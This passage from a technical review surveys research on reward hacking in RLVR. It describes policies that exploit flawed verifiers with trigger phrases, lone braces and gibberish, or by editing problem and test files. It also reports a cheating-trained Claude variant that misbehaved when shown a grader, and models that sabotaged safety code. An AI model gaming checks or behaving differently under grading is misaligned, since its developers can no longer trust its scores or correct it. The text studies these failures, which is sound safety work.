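The pattern held when Egashira and colleagues repeated the main experiments with three random seeds, two other training algorithms, and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. The "Certainly" trigger led to a plateau and the "python" trigger to a collapse each time, though the level of the plateau varied. One run with Dr. GRPO and approximate answers held its plateau until around step 200 and then began to decline slightly, so a plateau doesn't always last.

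Starting with a lower f did not protect accuracy. When Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted approximate answers, keeping only those above or only those below the true value, the verifier passed fewer wrong answers at the start, but accuracy ended lower than with the full range, especially for OLMo. They suggest that the one-sided range steadily pushed the policy towards overestimating or underestimating.

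Policies can also learn to avoid false negatives, which is usually much less harmful. When the verifier rejected correct answers that contained a common formatting mark, both models finished within half a point of clean training. A harsher verifier rejected every answer in English, so n began near 1. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at the task, after a delay.

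Errors can interact in ways that are hard to predict from testing each one alone. Egashira and colleagues combined the rule against English with the "Certainly" trigger, giving the rule priority when both applied. Qwen again switched to Chinese, so it stopped writing "Certainly" and its learning was only delayed. OLMo collapsed completely under the same verifier.

### The effect of a trigger's frequency and associated behaviour

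To find out what separates a plateau from a collapse, Egashira and colleagues defined a trigger's conditional advantage. It is the average advantage, calculated with the exact verifier, of the responses that contain the trigger:

C = (sum of oracle advantages over responses with the trigger) / (number of such responses)

In the earlier example, where two of eight rollouts are right, each right rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. A trigger that appears in one right and two wrong rollouts has a C of +0.19. C is positive because a third of the rollouts with the trigger are right, compared with a quarter of all rollouts.

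They then used three-word phrases as triggers and trained OLMo once for each of about 60 phrases. Half the phrases had a positive C before training and half a negative one. These are four of the results:

| Trigger phrase | C before training | Share of responses before training | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
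| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

Before training, the last two phrases were about equally strong signs of a wrong answer, but "reason step by" was twice as common as "let me verify". With "reason step by", the policy ended up repeating the instructions from its prompt and giving no answer. With "let me verify", it stopped using the phrase and learned the task almost as well as with an exact verifier. Similarly, in the three-response example, a false pass spreads if it starts out more common than the right answer and declines if it starts out rarer.

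When a phrase had a positive C, it spread even if it was less common, because the policy learned it along with correct solution steps. These phrases caused plateaus because the policy still solved many problems but received full reward whether or not it solved them.

In the four examples, the product of conditional advantage and initial frequency doesn't predict the drop in pass@1. In the order of the table, the products are about +0.033, +0.011, −0.008 and −0.017, while final accuracy rises from 68% to 89% over the first three examples and then falls to 2%. Gupta and Joshi summarise these results as a drop that follows the product, but Egashira and colleagues name the two factors without making that claim. The sign of C and the initial frequency have to be considered separately.

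The phrases each appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's responses, so the experiment doesn't show what happens with much rarer triggers. Each phrase had only one run, and 18 runs reached a time limit before completing their planned 300 steps. A developer could measure both factors before training, but only for a trigger they already suspect, and measuring C also requires an oracle.

The outcome also depends on how reliably the trigger works. When "python" earned a false pass only half the time, the policies did not exploit it and learned almost as well as with an exact verifier. When it earned one 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. The Qwen policy began to collapse, started recovering after around step 100, and finished below clean training.

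Gupta and Joshi say the half-firing trigger failed because its conditional advantage, C, was too low. That can't be the reason if the term has its original meaning, because C uses the exact verifier's scores and doesn't depend on how often the trigger fires. The advantages the policy actually receives explain the failure better. If a wrong response with the trigger passes with probability p, its expected advantage is (p − m)/σ, and a right answer's is (1 − m)/σ. At p = 0.5, the trigger loses its positive advantage once half of all responses pass. At p = 0.8, the trigger can spread much further, but right answers still have the higher advantage, so a policy that has begun to collapse can recover if it still produces some right answers. At p = 1, wrong responses with the trigger have the same advantage as right answers.

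### When false passes displace right answers

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* gives a general condition for this displacement. Like the paper's condition for accuracy to fall while reward rises, it assumes plain gradient ascent and no false negatives. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in parameter space that most quickly raise the log-probability of right responses, false passes and rejected responses. The share of rewarded responses that are wrong, h, grows whenever

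(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + h · ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The paper calls the first term leakage. It is positive when the change that favours right responses over rejected ones also favours false passes over right responses, and negative when that change works against false passes. The second term, hack bias, is never negative. It grows with h because false passes contribute to the update in proportion to their share of the reward. Hacking can therefore lead to more hacking, if the three directions don't change too much during training.

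The researchers checked the condition in a small simulated problem with eight prompts and a fixed list of responses to each. Initially, two thirds of responses passed, leakage was −1 and hack bias was 4h, so h should grow from the start only if it began above 0.25. The results fit this prediction. When h began at 0.1, reward and accuracy rose together. At 0.3, accuracy rose for a while and then fell, and at 0.5 it fell throughout.

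They then kept h at 0.3 and changed only the responses that the verifier correctly rejected. Accuracy began to fall almost immediately with leakage at +1, but kept rising with leakage at −3. A developer who studied only the false passes would have seen no difference between these cases before training.

The same paper includes a GRPO run with a real language model, Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint in which those two digits were correct and the earlier ones wrong, so a policy could earn the reward by copying the hint. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% false passes and 40% rejected responses.

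After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were right. This verifier has no false negatives, since a response that is right throughout must also have the right last two digits. The verifier gap is therefore just (1 − a)f, which gives

f = (m − a) / (1 − a) = (0.994 − 0.022) / (1 − 0.022) ≈ 0.994

A policy that reproduced the fine-tuning mixture exactly would start with a reward of 60% and an accuracy of 30%, and the verifier would pass a fraction f = 0.3/0.7, or about 43%, of its wrong responses. The verifier's rule stayed the same during training, but the share of the policy's wrong responses that it passed rose from less than half to almost all. By the end, about 98% of rewarded responses were wrong, compared with half in the fine-tuning mixture.

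This setting favoured hacking because false passes were as common as correct responses in the fine-tuning data and every prompt contained a ready-made exploit. The result shows how far the process can go, but not how often it happens in ordinary training. The paper also proves that, in general, the problem can't be detected from the training record alone, because the rewards and updates would have been identical if every accepted response had been correct.

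### Habits from before reinforcement learning

Whether a policy finds an exploit also depends on the model it started from. Egashira and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been tuned to follow instructions, using the same trigger that had ruined both base models. This model never wrote "python" during training, so f stayed at zero and the policy learned as if the verifier were exact.

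The instruction-tuned model did worse with other flaws. It reached a much lower plateau with "Certainly", and it collapsed under most versions of the verifier that accepted approximate answers, whereas the base models had only levelled off. Egashira and colleagues think the model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them did little to improve it.

Some features are also harder to produce reliably. When the verifier passed any response whose length fell within a certain interval, f mostly stayed below 0.3 and training was only delayed. The exploit spread furthest when the interval was around 300 tokens, about the length that responses reached under clean training.

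Earlier fine-tuning can teach a model habits that trigger verifier errors. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle as a small programming task. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it could edit both the file that stated the problem and the file that tested the answer. It could earn the reward by solving the puzzle or by tampering with either file. A separate check against the original problem served as the oracle.

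Only two of eight instruction-tuned models trained directly with GRPO learned to tamper, while the other six got better at the puzzle. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned those six on solutions written by o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, before applying the same reinforcement learning. As is common practice, they had kept only solutions that passed the tests. But o4-mini had sometimes tampered with the files when it couldn't find an answer, and those solutions passed too. They made up about 1.2% of the 15,599 examples.

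After this fine-tuning, the models still hardly ever tampered. During reinforcement learning, tampering peaked at 80% to 90% of rollouts for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and it exceeded 96% in their final evaluation. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero.

A control run supports the claim that the bad examples caused the change. When the researchers removed them and repeated the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, tampering stayed near zero and true accuracy reached about 78%. A few examples were thus enough to make the exploit available to the policy, and reinforcement learning then made it more frequent.

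The smaller models may have needed a higher concentration of tampering examples. In another test, Khalifa and colleagues fixed the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them tampering examples. Higher shares led to earlier tampering in all three small models tested. Llama-3.2-3B reached a tampering rate of about 80% even at the lowest share, which is 100 tampering examples. It had stayed below 20% after seeing almost twice as many in the larger dataset, which suggests that the proportion matters more than the number.

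Fine-tuning may also influence which exploit a policy adopts. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had been fine-tuned on o4-mini's examples, almost always disabled the tests. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to tamper through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the problem to one it could solve. Khalifa and colleagues attribute the difference to the fine-tuning data, although the two models also differ in size.

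*Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same environment with a set of demonstrations, 10% of which contained hacking. A policy trained only on the test result again quickly learned the exploit. The paper used a policy trained on the true reward as the clean comparison.

### When right answers are too rare to compete

A policy is more likely to settle on an exploit when it rarely earns reward by solving the task. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. They allowed the models to rewrite the function that tested their code but never prompted them to do so.

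Training went through the same three phases with five random seeds for each model. In about the first ten steps, the policy rewrote the tests in many rollouts, but the new tests still contained real checks that its own code failed. It then rewrote tests less often and, for about 15 steps, mainly tried to solve the problems, with little success. From around step 25 it went back to rewriting the tests, this time with versions that checked nothing. Wu and Tang call this return a rebound.

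They describe the first phase as failed hacking. It might equally have been an ordinary habit, since programmers often write tests alongside their code, and a test that the model's own program fails does not help it cheat. Either way, the models were already producing something close to the exploit before any reward encouraged it. Training then only had to select the rewritten tests that passed.

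Wu and Tang suspected that the rebound happened because legitimate solutions earned too little reward, and tested this in two ways. First they replaced the hard problems with easy ones. Phi-4-mini-instruct then kept solving problems and never rebounded, but Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which solved fewer, still rebounded. Next they capped the number of correct solutions that could contribute to each update, trying limits from 50 down to 10 out of 256 rollouts. Both models returned to rewriting the tests sooner when the limit was lower.

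The second test is more convincing because it changed how much correct answers were reinforced without changing the problems. Its result also fits how GRPO calculates advantages. With the experiment's 16 rollouts per prompt and a pass/fail reward, an exploit that is the only rollout to pass has an advantage of +3.87. If eight correct solutions also pass, the exploit's advantage falls to +0.88, and each correct solution is reinforced just as strongly as the exploit.

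By the end of training, Phi-4-mini-instruct rewrote the tests on 99.9% of test problems when it had permission to, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct did so on 78.9%. Without that permission, they solved 1.2% and 1.9% of the LeetCode problems, respectively, while versions trained without access to the tests solved 15.2% and 6.8%.

The models kept some of their programming ability. On HumanEval, Phi-4-mini-instruct still scored 57.3%, compared with 68.2% for the version that never had access to the tests. Its near-total failure on LeetCode was therefore probably due in large part to a habit tied to that kind of task. A policy that has learned to hack can score low because it no longer generates real solutions, even if it still could.

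### Hacking outside the original environment

A model that learns one exploit can go on to use different ones on other tasks. Khalifa and colleagues took three models trained on the number puzzle and tested them on HumanEval, where the models could see some of the tests but not change them. A language model judged whether each solution that passed the visible tests did so by copying their expected results. From before any of this training to after reinforcement learning, the share judged to have copied rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For Qwen3-8B, it was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning.

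The models had not practised this kind of cheating in the puzzle, so they seem to have learned something more general than a single trick. When training on the puzzle penalised tampering, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on HumanEval fell from 38% to as little as 15%. This suggests tampering in the puzzle caused much of the increase. The exact rates are less certain because the judge's agreement with human labels was only moderate to substantial (kappa 0.60 to 0.81).

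In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic examined how far such behaviour spreads in a much more capable model. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, they deliberately trained a version of the company's Claude model on the worst training environments they could find, including malformed tasks that rewarded cheating. The resulting model, which they named Hacker Opus, cheated on many other graded tasks. It also hacked in a simulation of the conditions under which OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

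On tasks unrelated to hacking, benchmarks or grading, it behaved no worse than the regular model. It refused to help with a terrorist plot, or to escape onto the internet when someone tried to persuade it. But when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible, they could get it to do such things. The hacking had spread to other graded tasks, and adding a grader could turn an otherwise unrelated request into one. The blog gives no rates, so it is unclear how often the model misbehaved or how small a difference from the regular model the tests could have detected.

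Other experiments found wider effects. In 2025, Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began giving harmful advice on unrelated subjects. Khalifa and colleagues also cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that Claude models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks later cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety-related code. Astral Codex Ten suggests that harmful training may spread less when the model has an innocent explanation for it, since the insecure-code requests had no such effect when the user said the code was for a cybersecurity class. This might explain the narrower result for Hacker Opus, but the blog offers it only as a guess.

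If hacking depends on signs that the model is being graded, an audit of ordinary conversations could miss it. Anthropic has acknowledged a related failure in an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, writing that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for such behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that cannot be solved with permitted actions, and renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage the behaviour.

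## Training runs scored by both the verifier and an oracle

Several research groups have trained policies against a flawed verifier while also scoring them with a better check. When one trick exploited the flaw on most prompts, the two scores usually diverged, and true quality stalled or fell. Flaws that were each specific to one task inflated the reward but had little effect on accuracy.

### Sudden splits in the middle of training

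Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, with GRPO on DeepscaleR, a collection of maths problems. Their verifier first marked each answer with Hugging Face's rule-based checker, then used a small language model to judge the answers that had failed. This recovers some right answers that the rules reject, but it also rewards every wrong answer that the small model accepts.

The design worked with an off-the-shelf judge of 1.5 billion parameters. The policy's average over six maths benchmarks peaked at 57.3, against 55.0 when trained on the rules alone, and the training reward stayed close to the score from the oracle, GPT-4o. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the judge on about 20,000 examples of reasoning whose verdicts matched GPT-4o's. On the hard cases that the rules had failed, the judge's average precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62.

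This more accurate judge was worse to train against. At around step 450, the training reward jumped well above the oracle's score, which later fell steeply. The policy had started to answer with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long runs of meaningless text, and the judge marked both as correct. The static test didn't expose this weakness because its answers came from a competent reasoning model, which doesn't produce answers like these.

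The fine-tuned judge also failed on two other datasets. General-verifier, a judge that another group had fine-tuned, did not.

| Training data | Step where the scores parted (fine-tuned judge) | Rules only | Rules plus fine-tuned judge | Rules plus general-verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepscaleR (maths) | about 450 | 55.0 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| Skywork-OR1 (maths) | about 400 | 58.7 | 55.5 | 60.6 |
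| WebInstruct-Verified (general science) | about 200 | 41.4 | 35.9 | 45.0 |

The maths rows give the six-benchmark average, and the science row gives accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions. Each score comes from the best checkpoint of its run, so the table understates the loss of accuracy after the split. On the science data, the verifier gap reached about 0.2, and even the best checkpoint scored slightly below the untrained model's 36.4.

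GPT-4o served as the oracle and also supplied the verdicts used to fine-tune the judge. The judge and the oracle therefore probably shared some errors, which would make the measured gap too small. Benchmark accuracy also collapsed late in the DeepscaleR run, so the evidence of hacking there does not depend only on GPT-4o's verdicts.

It is less clear why the policy did not exploit the other judges. When Huang and colleagues tried deliberately bad answers, the off-the-shelf judge passed 23.6% of empty symbols and 20.8% of gibberish, while the fine-tuned version passed 29.5% and 10.6%. They suggest that their policy was too weak to exploit the off-the-shelf judge. Another possible reason is that training reinforces a wrong answer only if it passes more often than the average answer to the same prompt. A trick that works a quarter of the time is therefore reinforced only on problems the policy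 rarely solves. The strings that came to dominate the policy's answers probably fooled the fine-tuned judge far more often than the average for their kind, so how often a judge is fooled by its worst string may matter more than how often it is fooled on average.

Deterministic checkers can fail in the same way. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) used logic puzzles about trains. The model reads descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and must write a rule that tells them apart, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A lenient verifier checks only whether the rule gives the right direction for each train in the puzzle, so a policy can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

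The stricter verifier renames every train and car, leaves colours and other attributes unchanged, and tests the same rule again. A rule about red cars still works, but a rule that only lists names now refers to trains that don't exist.

Helff and colleagues trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO for about 500 steps each, one with a lenient verifier and one with a strict verifier, and logged both verifiers' scores in each run. In the lenient run, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The lenient score then kept rising while the strict score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. In the strict run, the gap stayed near zero. Since only the reward differed between the runs, this is good evidence that the lenient verifier caused the gap, although the experiment had just one run per verifier.

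The strict verifier is still not a full oracle. A rule that described each eastbound train in complete detail would still pass after the renaming, without capturing any pattern. The near-zero gap in the strict run therefore shows that the rules did not list trains by name, but they could still have listed each train's description.

Helff and colleagues also scored released models with both the verifier and the oracle on 1,000 puzzles. GPT-5 nano took the shortcut on 368 of them. GPT-5 mini did so on more than 80 at high reasoning effort, 32 at medium and none at low. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models never did. They conclude that the shortcut is specific to models trained with RLVR, but they had to presume the training method for OpenAI's models, and two Olmo 3 models trained with RLVR never took it. The comparison between Olmo 3 32B and Olmo 3.1 32B is more telling. Both had the same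 set-up, but Olmo 3.1 had longer reinforcement learning and took the shortcut on 13 puzzles, while Olmo 3 took it on none.

### Gradual splits under a lenient judge

A rubric-based verifier makes many small decisions about each response, and a policy can gain reward from lenient ones without writing anything odd. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions. They ran GRPO twice in each subject with identical settings, once with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and once with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open model. The oracle was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which applied the same rubrics to the same responses.

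Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of the medical criteria and 19.8% of the science criteria, judged against the panel's majority vote. GPT-OSS-120B wrongly credited 4.8% and 5.5%, respectively. These are shares of all verdicts, so the false positive rate f was higher.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward rose sharply in both subjects, while the panel's score improved much less and then flattened. With GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger judge, the two scores stayed close. Results on HealthBench, an external medical benchmark, were consistent with the panel's scores. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at its final score of 0.316.

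Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 steps apart to see what the policy was learning. Among the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit, they measured the share, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. The rise was almost the same when they repeated the GPT-4o-mini medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

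The share of undeserved credits can rise even if the policy exploits the judge at a constant rate, because the policy earns fewer deserved credits once real improvement slows. The plateau in the panel score and the decline on HealthBench are better evidence than the rising share that training had gone wrong.

The exploits were ordinary, and a developer watching for braces and gibberish would have missed them. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 undeserved credits and found three kinds in roughly equal numbers: the response met only part of a criterion, merely implied what the criterion required, or made a related but different claim. This mix hardly changed during training or between judges, though the weaker judge made about seven times as many such errors.

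The same experiments produced a possible warning sign that needs no oracle. The policy writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much less likely it would be to write the same responses without the rubric. A shrinking difference suggests that the policy now follows the rubric without seeing it. Within each of the four runs, this measure correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 or more, and its best point came within 100 steps of the panel's. Any two curves that rise early and flatten later will correlate strongly, so the close timing of the best points is the more useful result. The training reward peaked at or near the last checkpoint in every run, so a developer relying on it would have had no reason to stop earlier.

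### Flawed verifiers against an exactly computed reward

The oracles described so far can all make mistakes. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) chose a task where a program can calculate the true reward. The task involves access policies, which are lists of rules that allow or block an AI agent's tool calls. In the experiments, each decision depends on ten features of the request, such as the user's role, the login level and whether the message contains personal data. These features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to check them all.

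The language model sees the request, the rules and the decision, and writes two to four sentences explaining the decision. A program then extracts the features that the explanation cites. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the same decision whatever the other features are. It is a minimal sufficient reason if removing any feature would break that guarantee. The score uses two quantities:

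precision = share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal sufficient reason

recall = largest share of any single minimal sufficient reason that the explanation cites

true reward = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The program also subtracts penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

Suppose a decision has one minimal sufficient reason, consisting of three features. An explanation that cites exactly those three earns 1. Another that cites eight features, including those three, still has a recall of 1, but its precision is only 3/8, so it earns 0.55. One of the flawed verifiers checks only whether the cited features are sufficient, so it gives both explanations full marks.

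The rewards are graded, so m and a are average scores instead of pass rates. Arunkumar and colleagues took a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that they had already fine-tuned on example explanations and trained it for 150 steps against each verifier. The exact program also scored every rollout. Final scores come from 96 requests under four access policies that the model had not trained on. The model scored 0.731 on these requests before the 150 steps.

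They also audited the verifiers without using a policy model. For each of 60 requests, they wrote six test explanations, including a faithful one, one that cites every feature, and one that cites only irrelevant features. Selection error is the share of pairs in which the verifier gives the higher score to the explanation with the lower true reward, with ties counting half. The signed gap is the verifier's average score minus the average true reward on these explanations. Where the table gives two values, they come from two random seeds.

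| Verifier used in training | Selection error | Signed gap | True reward after training | Steps with no learning signal (of 150) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Sufficiency only | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |
| Recall only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 | 75 |
| Decision only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 | 137 |
| Noise, 5% per feature | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 | 0 |
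| Noise, 15% per feature | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 | 0 |
| Noise, 30% per feature | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 | 0 |
| Related features merged | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 |
| Outdated rules | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |
| Language-model judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 | 26 |

The policy clearly hacked the sufficiency check. By the end of the first run, its average score from the check on held-out requests was 0.940, while the true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667, leaving a gap of 0.273. The policy had learned to pad its explanations with more cited features, raising the average number from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The increase was clear within the first third of training. The explanations became shorter at the same time, so a length monitor would have missed the padding. Training with a verifier that scored only recall led to the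 same behaviour, with a final verifier score of 0.974 and a true reward of 0.692.

A verifier with 15% noise did about as much harm without inflating the reward. It randomly changed whether each feature counted as cited, and its score ended about 0.15 below the true reward. Similar losses of quality can therefore occur whether the verifier's score ends above or below the true reward. Because there were ten features, a 15% error rate on each altered at least one in about 80% of responses. The effect of an error also depended on which features the response cited, so the errors were not random in this report's strict sense, and the theory that random errors only slow learning does not apply.

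The decision-only check stopped providing a useful learning signal almost immediately. The prompt states the decision, so nearly every rollout repeated it correctly and scored 1, which left 137 of the 150 steps with no signal. The true reward ended at 0.714, too close to the starting score to count as a decline. The gap between the training reward and the true reward was large, even though the policy had learned neither the task nor an exploit.

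The verifier with outdated rules instead scored the policy more than 0.3 too low. This did no harm, because it still ranked explanations almost correctly and the advantage depends only on comparisons within a group.

The language-model judge used Claude Haiku to extract the cited features. Before training, it gave the policy's explanations an average score of 0.884, while the true average was 0.731, and the researchers informally expected reward hacking. But the audit found few ranking errors and a slightly negative signed gap, and the run ended level with the exact-reward runs. Although this was a single run, it shows that a positive gap before training doesn't always lead to reward hacking.

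### What the audit predicted, and what failed to replicate

Arunkumar and colleagues tried to turn the audit into a numerical forecast. They defined damage as the true reward after training on the exact verifier, averaged over both seeds (0.871), minus the true reward after training on the flawed one. Let s be the selection error and u the share of steps with a learning signal. Their fitted formula is

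damage ≈ β · s · u

where β is 1.81 for verifiers with a positive signed gap and 0.77 for those with a negative one. For a given amount of misranking, lenient verifiers did more than twice as much damage as harsh ones. The fit to the first sufficiency run is almost perfect, with a prediction of 0.206 and an observed value of 0.204.

But the formula fails when no step has a learning signal. In that case u is zero, so the formula predicts no damage, yet the policy would learn nothing, stay at 0.731 and miss the whole gain of 0.140. This may be why the formula predicts only about half of the damage from the decision-only check. The audit values in the table were measured after these runs, so the fit describes the results rather than forecasting them.

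To replicate the result, Arunkumar and colleagues committed to their predictions, then rewrote the training program in another software framework and tried eight configurations, varying the model, the precision of its weights and several other settings. The measured damage from the sufficiency check was above zero in all ten runs, by more than two standard errors in seven, and the check always led to more cited features than the exact reward did. The recall-only check did more damage than the sufficiency check under matching conditions (0.122 against 0.083), and lenient verifiers again did more damage for a given amount of misranking.

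The size of the damage did not replicate. For the sufficiency check, it ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 in the replication runs, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. The original formula predicted 0.311 for the first replication run, but the observed value was 0.084. For the decision-only check, it predicted 0.389, but the observed value was 0.033. Changing the size of the trained adapter, its numerical precision or the precision of the base weights did not restore the larger effect.

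Part of the shortfall arises because damage is measured as the gap in true reward between the exact-reward policy and the hacked policy. In one of the closest replications, the exact-reward policy reached 0.797 instead of the original 0.871, and the hacked policy ended at 0.714 instead of 0.653. Slightly more than half of the missing damage therefore reflects a weaker comparison run rather than milder hacking. Positive damage in the replication shows that the hacked policy ended below its comparison run, but not necessarily that its true reward fell below its starting value.

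One prediction about the policy did hold. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini showed almost no damage at first (0.017), but after longer fine-tuning had made it better at the task, the damage from the same verifier was 0.087. A policy may need some competence before it can exploit a lenient verifier, which fits Huang and colleagues' guess about why their off-the-shelf judge was not exploited.

The audit is thus reasonable for ranking verifiers and spotting lenient ones, but not for forecasting how much quality a run will lose. It also finds only the weaknesses that its test explanations cover. Arunkumar and colleagues' test explanations included padding, which is what the policy learned to produce. An audit of Huang and colleagues' judge would have missed the exploit if it had not included lone braces.

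The optimiser can also cause a collapse. An earlier version of the training program used larger steps, smaller groups and no limit on the size of updates. In that version, the run with 15% noise fell to a true reward of 0.083, but one run trained on the exact reward, which has no verifier error, also fell, to 0.401.

### Inflated reward with almost no loss of accuracy

The weak unit tests studied in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* did far less harm. They raised training reward by 8.37 points compared with runs rewarded by a much larger set of extra tests, while held-out accuracy ended only 0.20 points lower. The main runs trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 tasks from MBPP. The main criterion, set before any data were collected, was whether the weak tests lowered held-out accuracy by at least 1.5 points.

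Rewarding policies with the weak tests lowered accuracy on 292 held-out tasks by at most an estimated 0.75 points. Both sets of policies had improved by about 2 points over the starting model, so the difference is not small merely because training failed in both cases. Results on the training tasks were also close. Policies rewarded by the weak tests wrote programs that passed both test sets 50.0% of the time, and the other policies wrote programs that passed the extra tests 50.4% of the time.

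The 8.37-point difference is between two sets of policies, each scored by its own tests, so it is not a verifier gap as defined by g = m − a. It still shows how much a weak verifier can raise the reward without changing what the policy can do.

This happened even though the weak tests often misdirected training. In 11.9% of the groups in which at least one program passed the weak tests, every passing program failed the extra tests, and those programs received all the positive advantage. Some of them were correct and failed only because the extra tests have errors of their own.

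These false positives have little in common, which is a likely reason the policy did not get worse. A program that mishandles one task's edge case earns nothing on the next task, whereas a lone brace or a padded explanation can earn reward on many different prompts, so each success makes the trick more likely everywhere. For the weakest test in the study, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were different from one another, and a search for known hacking patterns found none. Mahmoud and colleagues' judge was lenient in the same few ways on every question, which may be why hacking grew there even though the policy had no single phrase to copy.

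As in the work on access policies, a check before training predicted where undeserved reward would occur. The study sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and recorded how often a program passed the weak tests but failed the extra ones. Across tasks, this rate had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false positives among rewarded programs during training. However, the undeserved reward did not reduce accuracy.

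The average could hide harm on some tasks. On the 47 held-out tasks whose own tests were weak, the policies trained on the extra tests finished 1.60 points ahead. In a second model family they finished 1.39 points behind, so the evidence is inconclusive. All the models were small, and a more capable policy might find exploits that work across tasks, such as tampering with the tests, if the training environment allowed it.

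### When the oracle misses the problem

An oracle that works on a weak policy may not keep working as the policy improves. In a separate exploratory study, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* asked two large models to tell correct programs from wrong ones that had passed the weak tests. Each model's score is the probability that it ranks a correct program above a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. On programs from the small trained policies, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.894 and MiMo-v2.5-Pro scored 0.786. On programs they had written themselves, they scored 0.617 and 0.639.

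The drop does not seem to come from the judges favouring their own work, because the scores stayed between 0.59 and 0.64 when the two models judged each other's programs. Stronger models' mistakes were probably harder to see. The study covers only two judges and one dataset, and the programs came from different sets of tasks, so the size of the drop is uncertain. If the drop is typical, an oracle would become less reliable late in training, when the developer most needs it.

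A policy can also learn to fool the oracle. In the case mentioned earlier, from *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Yixin Liu and colleagues, 2026), policies trained against reasoning judges also deceived the gold judge, so comparing the two judges' scores would not have revealed the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues reduced this risk by using an external benchmark and judges from three companies, although all three judges are language models.

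Even a judge that makes no errors cannot correct a rubric that omits something important. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the stronger judge, judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy to the original model, but judges assessing overall quality without the rubric preferred the original. The trained policy's responses had become more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

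The reward formula helps explain this. It adds up the weights of the criteria a response meets, and all the weights in these datasets were positive. Adding a claim could therefore raise the score, and a false or irrelevant claim usually didn't lower it unless a criterion ruled it out. Mahmoud and colleagues found that criteria asking for particular content were associated with longer responses, more claims and lower overall ratings, though this evidence is only correlational.

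Such a failure does not show up in the gap between a verifier and an oracle that share a rubric, because neither scores what the rubric omits. A better judge would narrow the gap without improving the responses. A comparison with judges who had no rubric exposed the problem, but those judges have their own preferences, so their verdict is also only evidence about quality.

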